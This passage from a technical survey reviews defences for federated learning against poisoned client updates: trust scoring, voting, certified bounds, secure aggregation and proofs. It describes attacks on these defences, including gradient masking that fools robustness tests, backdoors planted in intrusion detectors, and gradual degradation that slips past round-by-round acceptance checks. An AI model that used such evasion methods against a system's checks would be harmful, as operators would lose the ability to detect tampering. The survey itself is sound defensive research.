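The filters described so far compare clients with each other, so they depend on an honest majority. A server with its own small, clean dataset has a reference that doesn't depend on the clients.

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own data in each round and obtains an update $g_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between the client's update and its own:

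$$S_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_i S_i}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

An update in the same direction as the server's gets a score of 1. An update at 60 degrees to the server's gets 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets 0 and has no influence. The rule also rescales every update to the length of the server's, so a client can't gain influence by sending a larger update.

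FLTrust did best in the benchmark and against XFED, where the trusted dataset had only 100 examples. But the result depends on how well those examples represent the clients' data. Mouri and colleagues varied the share of the trusted dataset that came from a single class. At 10%, the model's clean accuracy was 73.9% without an attack and fell by 8.8 points under XFED. At 90%, it was 60.2% without an attack and fell by 17.1 points. A biased trusted dataset therefore harms the model even if every client is honest, because the server gives less weight to updates from clients whose data differ from its own.

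Mouri and colleagues object that holding client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. This is less of a problem if the server can use public data or pay people for examples, but for hospitals, even 100 representative records might be hard to obtain. The extra computation is small, even in FAT, where the server would presumably also have to compute its reference by adversarial training. With 100 examples and ten PGD steps, one epoch takes 1,100 forward-backward passes.

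*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data in a simpler way. The server measures the loss of each client's model on the trusted data it holds, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models with low losses. If five models have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.1 and 2.5, it keeps the first three. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and the method can work even if most of them are, as long as at least one client is honest.

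Those advantages depend on strong assumptions. Every client has to take part in every round, and the clients' data should resemble the server's. Kritharakis and colleagues simulated only ten clients, and the attacks they tested were mislabelled data, reversed updates and random noise. A model with a backdoor can have a low loss on clean data, so it would probably be in the group the server keeps. And because the method always splits the clients into two groups, it also excludes some honest clients when nobody is attacking.

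### Voting among separately trained models

Voting limits the damage a malicious client can do and, unlike filtering, does not require the server to recognise malicious updates. The server divides the clients into groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker sends. Suppose 20 groups vote on an image, with 17 votes for the correct class and 2 for the runner-up. In the worst case, each malicious client is in a different group and turns a correct vote into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. Seven malicious clients leave a result of 10 to 9, which is still correct, but eight reverse it. If $\Delta(x)$ is the margin on input $x$, with one vote subtracted if a tie would go to the wrong class, the certified accuracy for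 $m$ malicious clients is

$$CA(m)=\text{share of test inputs with }\Delta(x)\ge 2m$$

FLCert, a voting method from 2022, assigns clients to groups at random. With non-IID data, some groups may then have no client with pictures of a certain class, and their models vote wrongly on it. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give each group a complete mix. Every client first trains for one pass through its data, and the server uses the resulting updates to work out which clients have similar data. It then spreads similar clients across the groups, so that each group gets one of every kind.

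The test had 100 clients in 20 groups. Each client held only two of the ten classes, which is an extreme form of non-IID data. Without malicious clients, the two methods were equally accurate on MNIST with 50 images per client, at about 90%. The table shows how many malicious clients each method tolerated before certified accuracy dropped below a given level.

| Certified accuracy above | FLCert | CARVY-FL |
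|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert at comparable certified accuracy. The grouping went wrong in one of the ten trials with 50 images per client and one of the ten with 500, but even then CARVY-FL did better than FLCert.

Nakada and colleagues also ran a real backdoor attack. With a single shared model and no filter, one to three malicious clients among the 100 made the backdoor work almost every time. They did this by enlarging their updates, which a norm limit would have restricted. CARVY-FL resisted the attack better than FLCert until malicious clients had reached about half the groups. With 10 or 11 malicious clients, it sometimes did worse, because the test put each of them in a different group, while FLCert's random assignment put several in the same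 one. An attacker could also influence which group its client joins in CARVY-FL by sending a misleading first update, which is impossible with random assignment.

To answer locally with voting, a device has to store 20 models and run all of them on every input. Training takes about as much computation as before, because each client trains only its own group's model. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. In the MNIST test, this was 250 images per group, which is enough for handwritten digits but would not be enough for harder tasks or for adversarial training.

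The guarantee also depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of the population. Twenty groups can withstand at most about ten malicious clients, whether there are 100 clients or a million. To withstand the 1,000 malicious phones in the earlier example, the server would need at least 2,000 groups, each with its own model. This makes voting plausible for a consortium of institutions with proper servers, but not for a large population of phones. Even for a consortium, the certificate covers only poisoning, not adversarial examples sent to the finished models.

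## Poisoning aimed at the model's robustness

A federated model can lose its resistance to adversarial examples without losing clean accuracy. FAT usually lowers clean accuracy, by about ten points on FE-MNIST. A malicious client that undoes the robustness gained from FAT may therefore raise clean accuracy, the score most operators watch.

Most checks test for damage to ordinary performance, and the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) classes poisoning as a threat to performance. In *BRFID* (2026), a federated system for detecting network attacks, one of three clients trained on flipped labels. The shared model stayed accurate, but the malicious client's own validation accuracy dropped sharply, which exposed it. A client that trained on correct labels but left out the adversarial examples would not show this drop.

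*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had already described this threat. An attacker could make adversarial training less effective in general, or leave the model vulnerable to particular kinds of adversarial example. Some attacks remove the model's robustness, which a PGD test reveals, but others replace it with gradient masking, so the model still passes the test.

### Faking robustness with gradient masking

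If the gradient is zero, it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image, so the model passes the test whether or not it is robust.

Very large scores can prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the right class leads by 5 points, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a gradient that PGD can use. If every score were 100 times larger, the lead would be 500 and the probability about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The larger scores don't change the model's answer to any image, so every adversarial example that fooled the model before still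 fools it, but PGD can no longer find it.

Zizzo and colleagues (2020) tested whether malicious clients could introduce this kind of masking into a model that honest clients were training adversarially. The server used Krum, which adopts a single client's update in each round. Of the 51 clients, 24 were malicious, the most that Krum can tolerate. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Masking doesn't stop a transfer attack, which needs no gradients from the model. The last row gives accuracy under PGD after the scores are divided by a constant, which undoes the masking.

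| Test | MNIST: honest clients | MNIST: 24 malicious | Fashion-MNIST: honest clients | Fashion-MNIST: 24 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.41 | 88.42 | 85.49 | 77.33 |
| Standard PGD | 81.82 | 81.99 | 70.02 | 67.41 |
| Transfer attack | – | 12.64 | – | 33.74 |
| PGD with rescaled scores | – | 0.29 | – | 4.19 |

On MNIST, the standard PGD score was slightly higher with the attack than without it, although the model had almost no robustness left. The attack was easier to detect from clean accuracy, which fell by eight or nine points. An operator who compared each version with the last would probably notice the drop.

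The masking attack depends on precise values for many weights at once. It failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which mix values from several clients, whereas Krum passes on one client's values intact. Zizzo and colleagues advise against Krum for anyone who wants adversarial robustness.

They used ALIE instead against the trimmed mean and Bulyan. This attack keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. It is meant to stop the model from converging and doesn't target robustness in particular.

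| Dataset and rule | Malicious clients | Clean: no attack | Clean: attack | Adversarial: no attack | Adversarial: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 99.03 | 93.98 | 92.82 | 46.20 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 99.06 | 96.57 | 92.71 | 79.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 85.07 | 70.02 | 69.07 | 50.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 88.94 | 78.09 | 69.97 | 60.09 |

With the trimmed mean on MNIST, the attack lowered clean accuracy by five points and halved adversarial accuracy, but on Fashion-MNIST the two fell by similar amounts. The adversarial scores are the best each model reached at any point in training. The trimmed mean reached 46.20% only briefly, and its robustness then dropped quickly.

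Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. But Bulyan faced only 12 malicious clients, half as many as the other rules, because the researchers gave each rule the largest number it can tolerate. The experiment doesn't show which rule would do better if all of them faced 12.

### Removing robustness while clean accuracy stays high

In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), Kim, Li and colleagues designed an attack specifically to undo adversarial training, and they extended the work in 2025. The attacker, who must control at least one client, wants a model that fails on adversarial examples but still does well on unaltered inputs.

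In the simplest version, a single client sends one update that turns the robust model into an ordinary one. It enlarges this update to outweigh the honest clients (39 of them on CIFAR-10), like the client that sent −11 in the earlier example. The table gives the results under plain averaging, in per cent.

| Data | Clean: FAT | Clean: after attack | Adversarial: FAT | Adversarial: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
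| CIFAR-10 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 42.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 51.6 | 0.1 |
| Fake News | 72.8 | 78.6 | 38.0 | 5.6 |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, so an operator who checked only that would have welcomed the new version.

These figures assume that the attacker already has a good model without robustness. Kim and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable, but they found that a few colluding clients can make such a model from the robust one the server sends them. Networks lose robustness quickly, and ten rounds of further training among the malicious clients were enough. A model made by only a few clients was less accurate on clean images because it overfitted to their small amount of data, so fewer attackers would find it harder to keep clean accuracy high.

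#### Repeated small updates

Robust aggregation stopped the single large update. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy was 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, close to the 42.7% without an attack. A norm limit should also help against an update this large, although the published results don't include one.

The malicious clients then spread the change over many rounds. They can do this because no sharp boundary separates a robust model from an ordinary one. As Kim and colleagues mixed more of the ordinary model's weights into the robust one, adversarial accuracy declined gradually while clean accuracy stayed high. Most layers of the two models also produced nearly the same outputs. The robustness seemed to be concentrated in a few layers, since replacing five of the robust model's 21 layers with the ordinary model's cut adversarial accuracy from 42.7% to 8.3%.

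This suggested a hybrid defence that uses the median for those five layers and the trimmed mean for the rest. The table shows adversarial accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of attack with 40 clients. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout.

| Malicious clients | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
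| 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1 | 23.7 |

The hybrid helped, but its best result was little more than half of what FAT achieved without an attack. The malicious clients took smaller steps in the tests with heavier trimming, so the higher scores in those tests weren't due to trimming alone.

In all four tests, malicious clients outnumbered the values trimmed at each end. A trimmed mean cannot remove five extreme values if it trims only two or four. The results therefore show what happens when a server underestimates the number of attackers, and are weaker evidence about a trimmed mean with the right setting. The median, which always allows for the largest possible minority of attackers, lost only a little robustness until more than half of the clients were malicious.

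Kim and colleagues still prefer the trimmed mean for most layers because they believe that, unlike the median, it is compatible with keeping individual updates private. This distinction is doubtful, because the server needs each client's individual values to compute either one.

Another weakness of the attack is that a server can detect it with a PGD test. As with catastrophic overfitting, a few hundred labelled images would be enough to reveal the drop from 43% to nearly zero. The attack succeeds against servers that have no such images or never run the test.

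As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated either this attack or the masking attack on Krum. Both results come from experiments with small networks and at most a few dozen clients.

### Filters when only some devices can afford adversarial training

If only devices with enough computing power train adversarially, honest clients' updates fall into two groups, and an outlier filter may remove the smaller group.

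Suppose 15 of 40 clients train adversarially and push a weight up by 0.3, because a larger value makes the model more robust. The other 25 train on clean images and push it down by 0.1. The plain average is +0.05, so the weight moves in the robust direction. A trimmed mean that drops eight values at each end keeps 7 from the adversarially trained clients and 17 from the others, which gives about +0.02. The median is −0.1, the same as if the adversarially trained clients had not taken part.

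Kim and colleagues tested a similar split. In one setting, adversarial examples made up 40% of every client's data. In the other, only 15 of the 40 clients could produce adversarial examples, but the total number of examples stayed about the same. Adversarial accuracy was 14% lower in the uneven setting when the server aggregated updates with the trimmed mean, and 20% lower with the median. Some of this loss might also occur with plain averaging, because an uneven split increases client drift whatever aggregation rule the server uses.

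The split also lets a malicious client pass as an honest one. An attacker who wants to remove the model's robustness can send −0.1 for that weight, the same value an honest phone sends if it lacks the memory for adversarial training. The server could ask each client whether it trained adversarially, but it cannot check the answer.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* proposes leaving adversarial training to the more powerful devices, and claims that its method can be combined with any robust aggregation rule. It also notes that most of these rules depend on honest clients having similar data. A federation that relies on a minority of clients for robustness would need to test the combination first, since the aggregation rule may discard those clients' updates.

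#### How Lorica filters updates

*Lorica*, the method for training small add-ons to a large model, compares each client only with others like it. In a preliminary test with 15 clients, the weights of one malicious client overlapped with those of honest clients with unusual data, so a simple distance limit would have excluded both. Lorica therefore sorts the clients into clusters with similar weights and takes the median of each cluster as its centre. If $\psi_i$ is client $i$'s distance from the centre of its cluster, the server keeps the update only if

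$$\psi_i\le\tilde\psi+\kappa\,\mathrm{MAD}$$

Here $\tilde\psi$ is the median distance in the cluster, MAD is the median amount by which the distances differ from $\tilde\psi$, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the filter is. For distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, the median is 1.3 and the MAD is 0.2. With $\kappa=3$, the limit is 1.9, so the server rejects only the client with distance 4.0.

In tests of Lorica, the successor to Sylva, 5 to 15% of the 15 clients were malicious, or about one or two clients. Some flipped their labels, and others used MPAF, an attack that sends manipulated model updates. On all four image sets, Lorica had higher clean and adversarial accuracy than Sylva combined with either the median or the trimmed mean. The gap widened as the share of malicious clients grew.

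Both attacks are designed to damage the model in general, not to remove its robustness while preserving clean accuracy. An update that removes only robustness may stay close to the centre of its cluster. Clusters also contain fewer clients than the whole federation, so two colluding clients could form a majority in a cluster of three and move its centre. The paper warns that attackers who adapt or collude could escape detection by imitating honest updates.

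### Certifying the combined model

A server can also test the model after each round, without trying to work out which clients are honest. Testing with PGD is not enough, because gradient masking makes successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating bounds on the model's outputs under every permitted change to an image. These bounds don't depend on finding a successful attack, so gradient masking can't conceal a weakness from this test.

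#### How the bounds work

The calculation replaces each input value with a range and follows the ranges through the network. Suppose an image has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both 0.3, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.2. The score for the right class is $2x_1+x_2$, and the score for the wrong class is $x_1-x_2$.

If we calculate the ranges separately, the right class scores between 0.3 and 1.5, and the wrong class between −0.4 and 0.4. The ranges overlap, so the attack might succeed. But this ignores the fact that both scores depend on the same two values. A zonotope keeps track of the connection by writing each value as a centre plus error terms:

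$$x_1=0.3+0.2\,\epsilon_1,\qquad x_2=0.3+0.2\,\epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The difference between the two scores is then

$$(2x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=x_1+2x_2=0.9+0.2\,\epsilon_1+0.4\,\epsilon_2$$

which is never below 0.3. The right class always wins, so the server can certify this image.

Real networks also contain steps that set negative values to zero. A zonotope can't represent such a step exactly if the value could be either positive or negative. The calculation then adds an error term to cover both cases, which loosens the bounds. After several layers, the bounds may be too loose to certify an image even though no attack on it would work.

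The server therefore uses two measures. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose class provably can't change. Certified loss shows how far the bounds are from proving this:

$$L=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{q\neq y}\,(z_q-z_y)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $q$ is any other class, and $z_q-z_y$ is the largest difference between their scores that the bounds allow. The loss is 33 if a wrong class could lead by at most 33 points, and zero if no wrong class could lead, in which case the image is certified.

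#### What the bounds revealed

Zizzo and colleagues simulated 500 clients, of which 175 were malicious. The server picked five per round and combined their updates with the median. Malicious clients were the majority, and so controlled the result, in almost a quarter of rounds. The attackers waited for such a round late in training, then replaced the model with one of their own. One replacement had gradient masking, and the other had a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern of stripes, which was weaker than the changes the model had learned to resist.

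The table compares the replacements with the honest model. It gives certified accuracy for small changes (0.1 of the brightness range on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10) and certified loss for the full bounds used in training (0.25 and 8/255).

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78 | 92.03 | 91.4 | 33 |
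| MNIST, gradient masking | 97.23 | 95.22 | 0.0 | 44,000 |
| MNIST, backdoor | 98.81 | 94.10 | 0.0 | 202 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71 | 40.24 | 60.0 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient masking | 78.35 | 44.17 | 0.0 | 370,000,000 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 74.70 | 32.47 | 41.0 | 15,000 |

On MNIST, both replacement models looked more robust than the honest model under PGD, but the server couldn't certify any image with either. At the full bounds, certified accuracy was zero for every model, including the honest ones, so only the loss distinguished them.

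The server accepts a new version if its accuracy scores are at least 90% of the previous round's and its certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round. The CIFAR-10 backdoor would have failed even without certification, because it cut PGD accuracy from 40.24% to 32.47%, which is 81% of the earlier score. The other three replacements would have passed the clean and PGD tests, so only certification exposed them.

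#### An attacker who knows which images the server checks

The bounds are sound, so no attack within the certified bound can change the model's prediction for a certified image. The attacker can only make a model that has good bounds on the images the server checks and is weak on all others. Zizzo and colleagues told their strongest attacker exactly which images the server checks.

This attacker could succeed on MNIST if the server checked only certified accuracy at the small bound. The resulting model resisted small changes but failed under the larger ones it was supposed to withstand. When the server checked certified loss at the full bound, the attack worked for small sets of images but had found no solution for 500 images after 72 hours. The server in the experiment checked 1,000. Models that met the requirements for more images also became more robust in general, which defeats the purpose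 of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model.

A solution may exist even if a 72-hour search fails to find one. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 network may have been too small to satisfy the attacker's conflicting goals, and that larger networks might satisfy them.

#### Cost and limits

Certifying one image can take a few seconds. The server checked 1,000 images on MNIST but only 100 on CIFAR-10, to keep the computing times similar. At three seconds per image, checking 100 images adds five minutes per round, or almost nine days over 2,500 rounds. The server does this work, so the phones do no extra computing but have to wait longer.

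The networks were small, with four weight layers in the MNIST model and seven in the CIFAR-10 model. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and these experiments give no evidence that the method would work on the vision transformers that Lorica trains.

The server also needs labelled data that no client trains on. Besides the images it certified, the server held 5,000 others for measuring clean and adversarial accuracy. As with FLTrust, such data can be hard to obtain, and if they don't resemble the clients' data, a model could pass every check and still be weak on the inputs that users send.

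The acceptance rule can also miss a gradual decline, because it compares each version only with the one before. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers join at random and can't degrade the model over many rounds, but Kim and colleagues' clients did degrade it this way. In their tests with smaller steps, adversarial accuracy fell from roughly 43% to 12% in 20 rounds, an average loss of about 6% of its value per round. If the decline were steady, every version would pass the 90% rule for adversarial accuracy. A server could catch such a decline by comparing each version with the best earlier one.

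### Teaching an intrusion detector to accept attacks

Poisoning can also disable a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. Intrusion detectors monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, and some are trained with federated learning. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues studied detectors for internet-connected devices, such as household cameras, in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). A security gateway in each home monitors the devices' traffic, trains a local detection model on it and sends the model to be combined with others.

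According to the survey *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), the attack adds small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data, which slowly builds a backdoor into the detector. The detector comes to treat that traffic as normal. It can still recognise other attacks, so the backdoor is hard to detect from its overall accuracy.

*DÏoT* (2018), which describes a federated detector of this type, explains that one compromised device in the home could be enough to poison the detector. The gateway learns from whatever traffic passes through it, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the gateway or tamper with an update. The paper assumes that devices are clean when they are first installed. If so, the initial training is safe, and the risk comes when the detector retrains on newer traffic. A malicious owner could also tamper with the gateway directly.

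The more recent *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% or less of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a detector. The researchers could even put the trigger in harmless traffic during training, and the detector later misclassified malicious traffic with the same trigger. Existing backdoor defences had difficulty detecting it. In a federation of 100 equal clients, a single client holds 1% of the data, though averaging its model with 99 honest ones might weaken the backdoor.

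Such a gap is easier to see if operators measure accuracy separately for each kind of traffic. If one type of attack makes up 1% of the test data, a detector that misses it every time can still score 99% overall. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), another federated intrusion detector, reports accuracy on the targeted class separately from accuracy on the other classes. Separate measurements reveal a detector that accepts a whole category of attacks, but they would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger unless the test traffic happens to contain that trigger.

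## When the server cannot see individual updates

Most filters for poisoned updates compare clients' updates with one another, so the server has to see each one. But an update can reveal the data behind it. In the first layer of a network, each unit computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from an image $x$. If a client takes one training step on a single image, and the loss changes with $z$ at rate $g$, the gradient is $g\,x$ for the weights and $g$ for the bias $b$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the server the whole image. With adversarial training, the server would recover the altered image, which looks the same to a person. Real updates mix many images and training steps, which makes this harder, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several reconstructions of private data from clients' gradients.

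### How secure aggregation works

In secure aggregation, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum. Say clients A, B and C want to send 3, 5 and 4 for one weight, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts. The masks are 20 for A and B, 71 for A and C, and 48 for B and C.

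| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20, +71 | 94 |
| B | 5 | −20, +48 | 33 |
| C | 4 | −71, −48 | 85 |

The messages add up to 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the same as 3 + 5 + 4. A single message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from it. However, a server that colludes with A and B can subtract their updates from the sum to find C's. Larger groups make this harder. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) write in *ACORN* that acceptable accuracy and privacy require at least 100 to 10,000 clients per sum, depending on the application.

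If C goes offline before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 27, because C's masks have not cancelled. To prepare for this, each client splits the secret behind its masks into shares and gives them to other clients. When C drops out, enough of the others send their shares of C's secret to the server, which reconstructs C's masks, 71 and 48. The server subtracts both and gets 8, the sum of A's and B's updates.

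But C may only be slow, and if its message of 85 arrives after the server has learned its masks, the server can work out that C's update is 4. The usual protocols therefore have each client add a second mask that it chooses alone. The other clients help the server remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both, so C's late update stays hidden and goes unused.

### Why most filters need visible updates

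The sum of 12 could also come from updates of 1, 1 and 10. The median is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the server can't compute it from the sum. Krum has the same problem because it needs the distance between every pair of updates.

Kim and colleagues classify the trimmed mean, like FedAvg, as a linear function of the updates and therefore compatible with privacy. The example shows that this is wrong, because the sums are equal but trimming one value at each end leaves 4 in one case and 1 in the other. Their hybrid defence has the same problem, since it uses the trimmed mean for most layers.

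General-purpose cryptography can compute a median of hidden values, but Lycklama and colleagues consider its overhead prohibitive here. Voting among separately trained models is easier to combine with secure aggregation. If the server assigns clients to groups at random, as FLCert does, it needs only the sum of each group's updates. CARVY-FL would need changes because it compares individual updates to form its groups.

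### Proving that an update is small

A norm limit needs no comparison between clients, so each client can prove by itself that it has kept to the limit. In RoFL, the client first sends a commitment to each value, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. For a value $w$ and mask $r$, the main part of the commitment is $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them:

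$$g^{3}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{5}h^{r_2}=g^{8}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server can combine the clients' commitments without opening them. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that every hidden value is within a certain range, which reveals nothing else about the values.

To limit the length of the whole update, the client must also prove that the sum of its squared values is below a set limit. This proof isn't enough alone because the arithmetic is modular. Modulo 100, for example, 10 squared counts as zero, so a client could send 10 for every weight and prove that its update has length zero. The client must first prove that every value is small enough to rule this out.

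The server also has to choose the limit. Honest updates shrink as training converges, so a fixed limit lets attackers send larger updates relative to honest ones later on. Lycklama and colleagues have clients report the length of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The reports reveal little about the data, and the median tolerates false reports from up to half of the clients.

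#### Bandwidth

RoFL needs a separate commitment for every weight, which takes a lot of bandwidth. In *EIFFeL* (2021), clients share the work of checking each other's updates. This allows any kind of check, not just a norm limit, but the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients. ACORN packs many values together and commits to the whole update in 256 bits. Bell and colleagues, who developed ACORN, compared the data each client sends, assuming 5% of clients are malicious and 5% drop out.

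| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 weights | 1,000 clients, 262,144 weights |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB (estimate) | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (estimate) |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

EIFFeL's own headline figure, 2.4 seconds per iteration on MNIST with 100 clients, doesn't show this growth.

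ACORN-detect adds almost no bandwidth, but it abandons the round if it detects cheating. If one client in a thousand is malicious and 500 take part in each round, about 39% of rounds include a malicious client that could stop them. ACORN-robust removes the cheating client and continues. Its bandwidth use rises steeply when more clients misbehave, reaching 14 MB in the larger setting if a third are malicious and a third drop out.

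ACORN-robust also takes more than ten round trips between the server and 1,000 clients to compute a single sum, and the server has to wait for slow devices each time. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes three round trips, however many clients take part. The clients encrypt their updates, and the server adds them up. A second, much smaller aggregation then adds up the keys, so the server can decrypt only the sum. Ma and colleagues report that *Armadillo* computes a sum up to seven times faster than ACORN-robust. It requires that fewer than a third of the clients in a round be malicious or offline, and its privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol.

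#### Time on the device

Bell and colleagues also measured how long each client takes per round under secure aggregation, with and without ACORN-detect's proof of the update's length. The table's last two columns are estimates for ten-step PGD, made by multiplying the training time by eleven and leaving everything else unchanged. All times are in seconds.

| Task and number of weights | Ordinary, no proof | Ordinary, with proof | PGD, no proof | PGD, with proof |
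|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 19,000 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 9 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 20.9 | 100.3 | 228 | 308 |

For the largest of these networks, the proof makes an ordinary round almost five times as long but a PGD round only about a third longer, because the time the proof takes depends on the number of weights and not on how the client trained them.

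However, robust models tend to be large, and the proof takes about 0.29 milliseconds per weight on a laptop. At that rate, proving an update to all 84.84 million trainable weights of ViT-B would take almost seven hours per round, while proving an update to the 2.06 million LoRA weights would take ten minutes. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower. Small add-ons like LoRA therefore make these proofs much more practical, but the server would have to use a plain average, because Sylva's rule for weighting clients compares their individual updates, which the server cannot see.

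Lycklama and colleagues reduce the work by having the server check a random sample of weights, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If the server checks 500 of 10,000 values, it has a 0.6% chance of missing every violation when 100 values break the limit, and a 95% chance when only one does. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack on so few weights would have to be very sophisticated. Bell and colleagues reject a similar shortcut in another system because one very large value can be enough to corrupt a model.

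*ByzSFL* (2025) claims faster proofs than RoFL and attributes part of the speedup to replacing RoFL's proof system with zk-SNARKs. In RoFL's tests, a zk-SNARK took 610 seconds for a proof that RoFL's chosen system completed in 5.5 seconds. The two papers prove different statements about differently encoded data, so neither result shows which type of proof system is faster in general.

These proofs still cover only simple properties. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems prove only lightweight statements to limit the clients' computation. A client could in principle prove that it performed a training step correctly, but a proof of adversarial training would have to cover every PGD step on every image.

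*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses dishonest servers. The server filters updates by their direction, then proves to the public that it applied the filter correctly. The proofs hide the updates and the number of rejected clients from the public, but the server apparently still sees the updates.

### Two servers or protected hardware

If two organisations each run a server, a client can split its update between them. Working modulo 100, it might send the number 4 as 61 to one server and 43 to the other. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and only the two totals together reveal the sum of the updates. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) lets the servers check the length of a split update. For large updates, this increases communication by a few percent, while Rothblum and colleagues report an overhead of 16 to 32 times for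 earlier methods.

A two-server design protects privacy only if the servers don't collude. Ma and colleagues argue that a company can rarely isolate its own servers from each other convincingly, and that using an outside operator adds engineering work and risk.

Protected hardware on the server is more flexible. Clients encrypt their updates for a sealed part of the processor, which decrypts them, applies a filter and releases only the result. Because the code inside has access to every update, it can run Krum, the median or any other rule. Before sending anything, each client has to check which code is running. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the operator publishes the code with its hash, a short fingerprint, and the client compares that hash with the one the hardware reports.

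The computing overhead can be modest. Birgersson, Artho and Balliu (2024), in *Sharing without Showing*, measured an average overhead of 1.6 times for sums, histograms and similar calculations in Intel's protected hardware. Those were cloud analytics tasks, and a filter for millions of weights might add more overhead. Clients also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposes moving the gradient computation itself into protected hardware on the server. In adversarial training, phones would no longer have to run the PGD steps, and their memory would no longer limit the training. Clients could still send mislabelled data but not arbitrary weights, since the server would do the training. However, the data would leave the device, though encrypted, and the server would do all the computing that federated learning was meant to spread across devices.

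It is unclear how much of this large operators use. Bell and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote in 2023 that large deployments for predictive typing use secure aggregation with one server. In 2025, Ma and colleagues described using a single server as the industry norm. Neither group reports that clients in these deployments prove their updates are within a norm limit, and public information about operators' practice in 2026 is scarce.

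### Tracing a poisoner afterwards

Another approach is to wait until the finished model makes a suspicious mistake, then find out whose data caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) does this for 10 to 20 organisations that share their data in encrypted form among several servers, which train the model together. At several points during training, the servers store a compressed gradient for every training example. To investigate a mistake, they compute the gradient for the misclassified input and measure how closely each stored gradient points in the same direction. An organisation's score is the average similarity of its closest-matching examples (32 in the main CIFAR-10 tests), because averaging over all its data would hide a few poisoned images among thousands of clean ones.

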